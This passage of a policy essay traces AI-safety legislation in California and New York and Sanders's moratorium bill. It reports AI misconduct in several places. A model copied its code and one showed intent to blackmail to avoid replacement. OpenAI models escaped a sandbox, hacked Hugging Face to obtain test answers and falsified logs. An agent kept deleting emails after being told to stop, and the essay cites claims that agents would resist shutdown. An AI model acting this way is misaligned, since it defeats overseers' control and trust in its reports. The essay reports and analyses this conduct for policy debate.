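- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
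- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The model had to cause the harm or materially help someone else cause it. The third item comes closest to loss of control, since it would cover an AI system that killed many people without anyone telling it to. The bill did not mention extinction. It also lacked protections that civil-rights groups wanted, such as rules against biased lending software and false facial-recognition matches.

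Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would shut the model down. The public would see a redacted version, and the state attorney general could ask for the full one.

Before releasing a model or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer also had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model. Neither Biden's order nor Schumer's roadmap contained such a prohibition. But SB 1047 did not require developers to get a license, and each developer would make the first judgment about its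 own model.

Under the bill, an independent auditor would check compliance every year from 2026. Developers would have to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours, including cases where a model acted on its own in a way no user had requested and demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have to identify customers who might be training a covered model. Employees and contractors could report dangers to the state without losing their jobs.

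The attorney general could sue a developer for violating the bill. If the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for a later violation. The state could also seek damages and court orders. An accident was not automatically a violation. A court would consider, among other things, how good the developer's safety protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, and how the protocol compared with those of similar developers.

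### The August amendments and the votes

Wiener had already made concessions by then. The European Audiovisual Observatory reported that he gave up a penalty for perjury and a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division. The bill had also demanded "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause critical harm. He changed this to reasonable care, a standard courts already use in negligence cases. Only a nine-member Board of Frontier Models remained of the new agency. It would sit inside an existing agency and have seats for the AI industry, open-source developers and experts on weapons and AI safety.

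The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, with no vote recorded for a fifth of its 80 seats. The Senate approved the amended version the next day by 30 to 9. Most Democrats in the legislature were therefore willing to regulate AI to prevent a catastrophe that had not yet happened.

### The Democrats who opposed it

The best-known Democratic opponents were in Congress. On 15 August eight California members of the House, including Zoe Lofgren, Ro Khanna and Anna Eshoo, wrote to Newsom against the bill. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, later called this an unusual intervention in state legislation. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called the bill well-intentioned but ill informed in a statement the next day. Opposition crossed the party's usual divide between left and center, since Khanna belongs to its progressive wing and Pelosi doesn't. Geography may better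 explain the split over the bill, since Lofgren, Khanna and Eshoo all represented parts of Silicon Valley.

The eight members called the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical." Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, had already told Wiener that the bill gave too much weight to existential risks and too little to misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes and lost jobs. She also thought AI testing methods were too immature to write into law. She set the warning aside without rejecting it as false, much as Janet Haven had before Schumer's forum.

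Lofgren's objections about open models did not depend on how likely a catastrophe was. She feared that companies would stop publishing models if they faced liability for what strangers did with the copies. The amendments partly addressed this by limiting the shutdown duty to models that developers "directly control," as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) explained. But a stranger who cheaply modified an open model would not become its legal developer, so the original company still had to take reasonable care that such versions did not pose an unreasonable risk. Her worry remained reasonable, although the people most afraid of extinction would have welcomed a little reluctance to publish such models.

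Universities came into the debate over SB 1047 mainly because their researchers depended on open models, which companies gave away. The bill would rarely have regulated a university directly, since none was likely to spend $100 million training a single system. Pelosi said she wanted academics and small entrepreneurs to lead in AI, not the largest companies. For universities, the bill also included a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but the plan would take effect only if the state paid for it.

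Opponents argued on economic grounds that companies might leave the state or withhold products from it, and Khanna added that the bill would punish entrepreneurs and small businesses. Khanna's point is hard to accept for businesses that trained their own models, given the $100 million threshold, though a start-up building on someone else's open model could have suffered indirectly. Leaving the state might not have helped a company much, because the bill's definition of a developer did not depend on where it had its headquarters.

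Wiener replied that the largest developers had repeatedly promised to test their models and that his bill would hold them to it. His supporters included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Groups with other interests, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women, also urged Newsom to sign. Actors had recently been on strike partly over AI replicas of themselves. SB 1047 would not have regulated those replicas, so the union seems to have seen a larger interest in making AI companies answer to the state.

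Companies were divided too. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Andreessen Horowitz, Martin Casado's venture-capital firm, also campaigned against it.

### Newsom's reasons

Newsom hinted at his decision on 17 September, at a San Francisco conference run by the software company Salesforce. He said he was weighing demonstrable risks against hypothetical ones and could not solve everything. He also worried that the bill would have a chilling effect on open-source developers. Both points were close to Lofgren's.

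Newsom (2024) began his *SB 1047 Veto Message* by writing that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and that he took seriously the responsibility to regulate them. He then made several claims, some better supported than others.

Newsom first argued that size was the wrong test. He said smaller, specialized models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the expensive ones, and that a law that ignored them could give the public a false sense of security. He was right about the smaller models. One trained on biological data could be more useful to a terrorist than a large chatbot, which is why Biden's order had set a lower threshold for such models. SB 1047 had no such threshold, and the state agency could not have lowered its $100 million minimum training cost to cover a dangerous model that cost less. This was a good reason to widen the bill but a weaker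 reason to veto it, because without SB 1047 California did not regulate catastrophic risks from models of any size.

Newsom's second objection was that SB 1047 did not consider whether an AI system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He said it applied strict standards to "the most basic functions - so long as a large system deploys it." Andrew Ng had made nearly the same argument to the Senate when he compared AI models to electric motors. Newsom's objection misdescribes the bill. A developer would have tested the model as a whole, not each of its functions, and the same model that writes a shopping list might also explain how to grow a pathogen. Like Ng's comparison, the objection also overlooks the possibility that a model escapes before anyone uses it.

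Third, Newsom demanded evidence. He would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities," and he pointed to the work of the federal AI Safety Institute. Yet he also agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur." These positions are compatible if laboratory tests and smaller accidents count as evidence, but Newsom did not say how much evidence would be enough, which made the demand easy to repeat against any later bill.

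When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors must face severe consequences. He disagreed with people who said there was no problem to solve, and thought California might well have to act alone if Congress did not. He rejected this bill, but he accepted the need for a law and did not dismiss the warning about catastrophe as false.

In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz replied to Newsom's veto message line by line. He wrote that the safeguards it described mostly required companies to have a safety policy, tell the state what it was and follow it. That is a fair description of the bill's safety protocol, but the bill also banned unreasonably risky releases, a much larger demand on companies.

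### A present-harm argument or an industry argument?

Newsom used the vocabulary of people who put AI's present harms first. His phrases "critical decision-making" and "sensitive data" could have come from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. He also reminded the legislature that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks in the previous 30 days. Those bills made it hard to accuse him of ignoring the harms AI was already causing.

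But they also weaken the case for the veto. SB 1047 did not repeal or delay any of those other bills, and Newsom could have signed it along with them. The veto gave tenants and patients no new protection. It directly benefited the few companies able to spend $100 million on a model and the investors and researchers who relied on them.

Newsom's choice of adviser also pleased the industry. He announced that Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist often called the "godmother of AI," would help lead a group to develop new safeguards. Fortune (2024) reported that Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 because she thought it would harm American innovation, and that her AI start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million. Li had a stake in the outcome as well as expertise, and Newsom balanced the group with other leaders.

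SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, is a better test of his reasons. If his main objections had been that SB 1047 neglected high-risk uses and regulated models by size, the new bill should have addressed them. It does not cover hiring, lending or health care, and it keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations while adding a test of company revenue. It leaves out the ban on risky releases, the required audits and the large fines. The veto message therefore looks like an argument about burdens on industry that also used the case for present harms. Newsom may have believed both arguments, but he later gave way on his objections about use and size.

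### The working group's report

Li led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Bommasani and Singer were the lead writers of the group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), and described their approach as "trust but verify."

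The report advised lawmakers to consider marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that of search engines and other older tools. It compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused cancer and hid it. Developers likewise know far more about their models than outsiders do, so the report recommended that they disclose the risks they find and how they deal with them. It also recommended requiring developers to report serious incidents and letting users report them voluntarily.

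The report partly supported Newsom on thresholds. It warned against relying on a single measure for every purpose and called for the state to be able to change both the numbers and the kind of measure. It was closer to Wiener on loss of control, saying that sufficiently capable systems might learn to deceive people and get around oversight, so someone had to monitor how companies used models internally as well as what they sold.

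SB 53 began in January as a smaller bill. On 9 July, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced new disclosure rules based on the report. By then, legislators also had more evidence of the kind Newsom had asked for. An analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described an experiment in which a model facing replacement copied its code onto the computer meant for its successor. In another, Anthropic's Claude 4 showed an intent to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. The committee's staff noted that these were research settings and that experts disagreed about the danger. They also quoted the 2023 extinction statement and listed loss of control among the concerns that had led people to sign it. Legislators therefore encountered the word "extinction" in the case for SB 53, although the law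 itself does not use it.

### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed the bill, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, gives its definition of catastrophic risk. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of these things:

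- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 names loss of control more plainly than SB 1047 had, and the legislature also listed it in its findings, next to hacking and biological attacks. But the law's threshold of 50 people is far below extinction. Democrats had turned the extinction warning into something closer to a rule about industrial disasters, which is easier for a court to apply and for a sceptic to support.

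Most of SB 53's duties apply to "large frontier developers," companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million the previous year. Each must publish and follow a framework explaining how it identifies, tests for and reduces catastrophic risk. The law sets no required level of safety for models. When a company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. These summaries are not public.

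Any frontier developer, large or small, has to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days. If people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law counts four kinds of incident:

1. someone gains access to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, or alters or steals them, and the result is death or injury;
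2. a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
3. the developer loses control of a model and the result is death or injury;
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to produce such deception.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. It no longer covers contractors, and other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, argued that late amendments had weakened safeguards that critics wanted. An engineer on a product team who discovered that a model was dangerous might not know which law protected her.

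A large developer that breaks its framework, misleads the public about it or fails to report an incident can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for the fine. Earlier, stricter versions of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, set a maximum fine of $10 million and had a lower revenue threshold of $100 million, according to the committee's analysis. They also let the attorney general change which developers the law covered. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the final version instead has the Department of Technology recommend changes, which the legislature would have to adopt.

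The Assembly approved the bill 45 to 7 on 12 September, as a California Legislature (2025) analysis records.

### One incident under both bills

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model using 3 × 10²⁶ operations, at a computing cost of $300 million. While writing software inside the company, the model gets onto the internet and attacks an electric utility, causing $600 million in damage but injuring nobody. Suppose also that the company had skipped a safety test it had promised in writing, and that a court considers this careless.

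| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the bill cover the model? | Yes, by computation and cost | Yes, by computation; revenue brings in the stricter duties |
| Is the damage large enough to count as catastrophic? | Yes, the line is $500 million | No, the line is above $1 billion |
| Must the company report the attack? | Yes, within 72 hours | Probably not, unless the model had deceived the company |
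| Must an outsider audit the company? | Yes, every year | No |
| What is the largest fine for the skipped test? | $30 million, or $90 million for a later violation, plus damages | $1 million |

The largest fine under SB 53 is less than the company earns in five hours. Because the company had lost control of the model, it would have had to report the attack within 15 days if even one utility worker had been injured. The injury would not have changed the maximum fine for skipping the test.

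The two bills differ more for a start-up with the same model and $100 million in revenue. SB 1047 would have treated it exactly like the larger company. Under SB 53 it would have to publish basic facts about the model and report critical incidents, but it would not need a safety framework or face the law's fines, which apply only to large developers. This saves young companies some money, but an attack on an electric utility would be just as harmful if the model used came from a start-up.

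SB 53 is broader in one way because it has no minimum training cost. If the cost of training a model of this size fell to $50 million, SB 53 would still cover the model, but SB 1047 would not.

### Why Newsom signed

The simplest explanation for why Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047 is that SB 53 required much less of companies. Wiener came close to saying so in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, where he recalled working "very hard with the governor" on a meaningful bill "that he would sign." Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by technology companies had weakened the bill, and legislators amended it "to address opposition concerns," according to the committee's list of amendments.

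Companies' acceptance explains less of why Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047. Anthropic supported SB 53, but it had cautiously supported SB 1047 too. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed SB 53 days before it passed, and the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed it unless legislators amended it further. OpenAI had also fought SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Newsom signed the bill without waiting for the industry to agree, though the industry had much less to lose than it had under SB 1047.

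The expert report helped Newsom change course without admitting a mistake. He had asked for science, and Li, who had criticized SB 1047, now endorsed disclosure and incident reporting. But the report doesn't fully explain SB 53, because it also discussed independent evaluation, and legislators dropped the required audits.

In 2024 Newsom could also cite federal work on AI safety under Biden as a reason for his veto, but by the time he signed SB 53, Trump had revoked Biden's order. Newsom had written that California might act alone "absent federal action by Congress," and Congress still had not acted. SB 53 does allow for federal action, because it lets the state accept compliance with equivalent or stricter federal rules on incident reports.

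Newsom was a possible presidential candidate, and being the first governor to sign a law on frontier AI safety was an obvious advantage. Sparing California's companies a stricter law the year before was an obvious advantage too. Ambition fits both decisions, so it can't explain why he changed his mind.

SB 53's lighter duties were probably the main reason Newsom signed it, with the report and federal inaction making that decision easier to defend. He said the law "does a little, not enough," as quoted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) by ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules. ARI complained that the state had no systematic way to check whether companies were keeping their own commitments and would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

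### SB 53 in 2026

The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and within six weeks a watchdog group called the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI's published framework required special safeguards against deception and sabotage for models with high cybersecurity risk. The group said that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached that level and that OpenAI had released it without the safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the group had misread the framework but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous." SB 53 is weak here because each company writes the rules it must follow and can make them harder to break by wording them vaguely.

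A much larger test came on 16 July, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with their usual safety filters off, in an environment that was supposed to have no route to the open internet. The models found a flaw, got out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to the test. Mission Local reported that, according to an investigation by the research nonprofit METR, about 700 agents joined the attack and agents falsified parts of their activity logs.

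This was loss of control in the ordinary sense, but SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold." Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion. KQED reported that the law also excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the law excludes deception only in a test designed to elicit it, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. Someone could therefore argue that the falsified logs made the incident reportable, but they would also have to show that the deception clearly raised the risk of a catastrophe.

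Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is probably right that the bill would have required a report. It counted a model's unrequested actions as an incident if they demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, and it had no exception for tests. It is much less certain that the bill would have prevented the attack. The safeguards it required before a model was used did not apply if a company was only training or evaluating the model. A shutdown switch helps only if somebody knows to use it, and Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test. Audits might have found the flaw earlier, as Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode suggested, but only if the auditor had looked in the right place.

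Most of the members of Congress who had written to Newsom in 2024 declined to comment or did not respond. Lofgren and Khanna said they did not regret opposing SB 1047. Khanna still thought Washington should regulate AI, and he wanted a federal AI safety institute with power over the training method he blamed for the attack. His position addresses who should regulate AI, but it doesn't justify the letter's description of the danger as hypothetical, since one of the things Wiener had warned about, a model acting outside its developer's control, had now happened on a small scale. By then Wiener was running for the House seat Pelosi was leaving, with hundreds of thousands of dollars in support from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI.

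OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. Less than a month after disclosing the Hugging Face attack, the company had said that its upcoming Astra model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, according to Fortune (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the attack. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Democrat who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

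Newsom's office defended the law as one the state could update as threats changed. In November Cuéllar, writing with Ziosi and colleagues (2026), argued in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 would affect AI policy well beyond the state. By early December Bonta and a state senator had gone further, proposing a bill with "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*. The state's first annual summaries of incident and whistleblower reports are due from January 2027.

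## Democrats out of power: Sanders, New York's RAISE Act and the data-center bill, 2025 to August 2026

From January 2025 Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress. Democrats in Washington could not pass AI laws without Republican votes, so their bills are better evidence of what they wanted than of what they expected to enact. Democrats could still pass state laws in New York and California.

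### Blumenthal and Hawley's testing bill

Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley left loss of control out of their 2023 licensing framework. On 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53, they introduced a Senate bill that dealt with it directly. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would have the Department of Energy test models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. A company that refused could not release its model and would pay at least $1 million a day.

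The tests would look for "scheming behavior," in which an AI system deceives its operators, and for loss of control. They would also help Congress judge whether AI could become superintelligent or "pose existential threats to humanity." If superintelligence seemed likely, the department would propose ways to prevent or manage it, including "potential nationalization."

Blumenthal had therefore backed a bill that treats extinction as something the government should investigate. But the bill sets no standard that a model must meet, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model with alarming test results, and Congress would decide later whether to act. The bill's definition of loss of control is also very loose, since it covers any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction," which chatbots do every day.

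People who feared extinction liked the bill anyway. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), from the institute where Eliezer Yudkowsky works, called the bill "an exciting step" toward preventing existential risks. Hawley made a broader public case for it, saying that national security, civil liberties and labor protections must not "take a back seat to AI," FedScoop reported. The bill also counts serious damage to civil liberties or labor markets as an "adverse AI incident."

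### How Sanders came to the subject

Bernie Sanders first focused on AI's threat to jobs. In 2025 he used his post as ranking member of the Senate committee on health, education and labor to investigate how AI would affect work. In a Guardian op-ed late that year, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, he reported that AI and robotics could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade, more than half of all jobs in the country. The estimate included the jobs of 89% of fast-food workers, 64% of accountants and 40% of registered nurses.

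The op-ed is a list of questions for Congress. Sanders first asked who should control the technology, then asked about work, democracy, friendship, the environment and war. He asked only at the end whether AI was "an existential threat to human control of the planet." He had recently held a public discussion with Geoffrey Hinton, who told him it was only a matter of time before AI became smarter than people.

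In December 2025 Sanders called for a moratorium on building data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. He wanted to give "democracy a chance to catch up" (The Hill, 2026). His argument was still mostly about work. Bowden, in *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development*, quotes him asking on CNN, "What are they gonna do when people have no jobs?" In the same interview he cautiously raised the end of human control, saying that the "science-fiction fear of AI running the world" was "not quite so outrageous a concept."

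Two months later he was less cautious. He spent part of February in California, where he planned to ask industry leaders mainly about working people and the economy, according to VTDigger (2026). He also met researchers there, who said the companies were building the plane as they flew it. Sanders (2026) warned in the opening remarks of *Artificial Intelligence*, a Senate speech on 25 February, that a superintelligent AI could escape human control and "pose an existential threat to the human race." He admitted that this might sound like science fiction and that he had failed physics in college, but said he was passing on what experts had told him.

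Most of the speech was about billionaires and jobs. Sanders cited a Stanford study that found a 16% relative decline in employment among younger workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as programming. This gave him some evidence that AI was already harming workers, but he relied on the judgment of people like Hinton for the risk of extinction.

Sanders could adopt the extinction warning without changing his earlier argument. He had long said that a few very rich people were making decisions that belonged to everyone, and a technology that might kill everyone made that complaint more serious. This may be why he took up the warning more easily than Democrats who admired the AI companies or hoped for their investment. His support is also weak evidence that the warning is true, since he would have wanted to restrain the companies anyway.

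### The data-center bill

Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York congresswoman, announced their moratorium bill on 25 March 2026. The Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) opens with findings, statements of fact that Congress would adopt with the law. The first is that experts and industry leaders "have warned about catastrophic consequences from unchecked artificial intelligence development and deployment."

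Most of the ten examples that follow are about jobs. Only one, Hinton's estimate of a "10 to 20 percent chance" that AI will "wipe us out," is an explicit extinction warning. Elon Musk's remark that AI was akin to "summoning the demon" comes close, but it shares an entry with his prediction that AI and robots will replace all jobs. A second finding collects calls for regulation or a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity." It quotes the 2023 pause letter at length, as well as a later statement by Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others in favor of prohibiting superintelligence.

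The bill would stop both construction and upgrades at AI data centers. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, and any other site that draws more than 20 megawatts and has the dense or liquid-cooled equipment typical of AI work. Building could resume only after Congress passed one or more laws that ended the moratorium expressly and ensured all of the following:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten working families' health and well-being, privacy and civil rights, or "the future of humanity."
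- Workers share the economic gains, through policies that prevent AI from displacing them and that spread the companies' wealth among the public.
- New or upgraded data centers do not raise consumers' electricity bills.
- They do not worsen climate change or harm the environment.
- The communities they affect can approve or reject them.
- They receive no government subsidy.
- They create union jobs with strong labor standards.

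Almost every part of the Democratic coalition could find its own demand in the moratorium. A family worried about its electricity bill, a union organizer, a civil-rights lawyer and an AI researcher afraid of extinction could all support it without agreeing on which danger was worst. Kamala Harris had tried to unite such people in 2023 by broadening the meaning of "existential," and Sanders did it by giving them a common target in data centers, which were large, unpopular and easy to see.

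Ocasio-Cortez made a case for the bill that did not depend on the extinction warning. She cited Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) using AI to watch Americans, sexual deepfakes of women and children, higher electricity bills and 54,000 layoffs, according to IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders, AOC Push for Pausing Data Centres to Regulate AI Progress* (2026).

The bill would protect against extinction only indirectly. It would limit the supply of computing power, which developers need to train larger models, but under the moratorium a company could still train a dangerous model in the data centers it already had. Requiring approval of products before release would be a much stronger safeguard, though Congress would have to write that law separately. Bengio and Stuart Russell asked the Senate for something similar in 2023.

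The conditions would also be very hard to meet. No law is likely to ensure that AI displaces nobody, so the conditions, read strictly, could keep the moratorium in place indefinitely, even if researchers learned how to control AI. A later Congress could still repeal it. The conditions make most sense as a campaign program for Democrats.

The best-known Democratic critic was Mark Warner of Virginia. At an Axios event in late March, he called the moratorium approach "idiocy" because it "simply means China's going to move quicker," The Hill reported. Most Democrats wanted more guardrails on AI, but few wanted to slow its development.

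Sanders had partly anticipated Warner's objection. His bill would ban exports of chips and other computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. The ban would hurt Chinese companies that depend on American chips but would not stop China from making its own. Sanders answered the objection more fully by arguing that the United States should talk to China.

### Four scientists at the Capitol

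At the end of April, Sanders held a public discussion at the Capitol with four researchers. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had organized the pause letter. David Krueger of the University of Montreal had initiated the one-sentence extinction statement. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance joined from China, where both sit on a national committee of experts on AI governance. The newsletter Pekingnology published a full transcript under the title *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*.

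This time Sanders spent a few minutes on jobs, mental health, privacy and elections, then said that losing control of AI "could have an even more frightening impact." He compared the technology to "a runaway train with no brakes." His first question was whether Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% was an exaggeration.

Tegmark thought Hinton was "sugarcoating it" and put the risk of ending civilization "a lot higher than 20%" if companies went ahead without regulation. Krueger put it at more than 50% if nobody did anything. Zeng gave no number. He agreed that nobody had scientific evidence of how to keep superintelligence safe, but he also worried about people who trusted today's AI because they thought it understood them.

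Sanders then asked how an AI system could become independent of human control. Krueger said that companies were building agents, systems that act on their own for long periods, and that nobody knew how to give them the right goals reliably. He said an agent with the wrong goal would resist being shut down, because it could not reach the goal once it was off. As a small example, he described a researcher at Meta who had asked an agent to tidy an inbox. It kept deleting emails after she had told it several times to stop.

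Zeng's answer was closer to Bengio's account of a gradual loss of control. He said people would lose control if they handed decisions to AI, or if it worked too fast for them to notice the danger. When Sanders asked whether even experts failed to understand these systems, Tegmark said he had given up his own research on their inner workings. He said the field was much closer to building something it could lose control of than to understanding it.

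The panelists disagreed about what superintelligence would do. Krueger pointed to the species that people had driven extinct and thought humans would probably go the same way. Zeng disagreed, because he thought scientists might one day build a "super altruistic" AI if people first learned to treat other animals better. Tegmark wanted to avoid the question by not building superintelligence, and to cure diseases with AI that people could control.

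Sanders asked Xue whether countries had cooperated effectively against the threat. Xue said their efforts were fragmented, and blamed geopolitical rivalry, the speed of the technology and uncertainty about the risks. Asked what China was doing, he listed data and cybersecurity laws, rules for generative AI and voluntary commitments by companies. He thought Chinese and American scientists could develop safety standards together. But none of the binding rules he named limits how capable a model may be, so his answer gave Warner little reason to think China would stop if the United States did.

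The Trump administration and parts of the American press criticized the event. The Washington Post's editorial board called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous "fantasy," and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the real threat to AI safety was letting another country set the global standard. Tegmark had offered a reply during the discussion, saying that Reagan and Gorbachev did not trust each other either, but each knew that nuclear war would destroy his own country. He argued that, similarly, whichever government built superintelligence first would only be the first to lose control of it.

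This works only if both governments believe the warning. If Beijing or Washington thinks it can control a superintelligence, it has a strong reason to build one first. Warner and Sanders therefore disagreed about control as well as China, since losing the race is a worry only for someone who thinks people could control what the winner builds.

The panel could not settle that question because nobody on it doubted the danger. Schumer had invited several sceptics to his 2023 forum on doomsday scenarios, but nobody on this panel raised their objections to particular steps in the argument. Sanders also told the audience that the Senate had held "no serious discussion about this existential threat." That overlooks Schumer's forum and Blumenthal's hearings, although he was right that Congress had passed no law in response.

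Sanders's record suggests that he came to AI through concern about jobs, although by the end of this period he was saying that he had come to it because of "a global crisis dealing with the survival of the human race." His Wall Street Journal op-ed that spring, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, still put extinction last, discussing work, loneliness, privacy, democracy and electricity bills before reaching Hinton and Bengio. The summary under its headline says that AI kills jobs, equality, connection, democracy "and maybe the human race."

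### New York's RAISE Act

New York Democrats had been working on a narrower law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Alex Bores, a Manhattan assemblyman and former computer engineer, and state senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the bill, which the legislature passed in 2025.

The RAISE Act's sponsors did not campaign on extinction. In an op-ed that the state AFL-CIO posted online, Bores (2025) compared the bill to building codes and asbestos inspections, and warned of "catastrophic harm to the public." The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors' announcement, gives bioweapons and automated crime as its main examples of AI risk. It also quotes the International AI Safety Report on "society losing control" of AI.

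The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version the legislature passed, closely resembled the California bill that Newsom had vetoed. Its most important provision prohibited a large developer from releasing or using a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm."

Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, opened negotiations by proposing to replace the bill's text with a near-verbatim copy of California's SB 53, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). She reportedly threatened to veto the bill otherwise, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). Her official reason was that the bill placed broad duties on developers "without adequate specificity," as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls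 Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

She signed the bill on 19 December 2025, after the sponsors agreed to rewrite it in the new year. She signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The rewritten text is the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026).

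| | As the legislature passed it | As Hochul finally signed it |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties? | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| How much harm counts? | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage |
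| Can a company release a model that poses an unreasonable risk? | No | Yes, if it follows its own published safety plan |
| How soon must it report an incident? | 72 hours | 72 hours, for a narrower set of incidents |
| What is the largest fine? | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Is there a dedicated office? | No | Yes, paid for by the developers |

"Unreasonable risk" is vague, so Hochul had a point about specificity. But she could have asked for a clearer ban, and the final law contains no ban. City & State also noted that a revenue test misses some Chinese developers, as well as start-ups that raise billions before they sell much.

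The sponsors did win several provisions that California lacks, including the shorter deadline for reports and an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. The final text is also plainer than the original about loss of control in one respect. It lists a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as a catastrophic risk in its own right, whereas the original definition of critical harm required a weapon or something like a crime.

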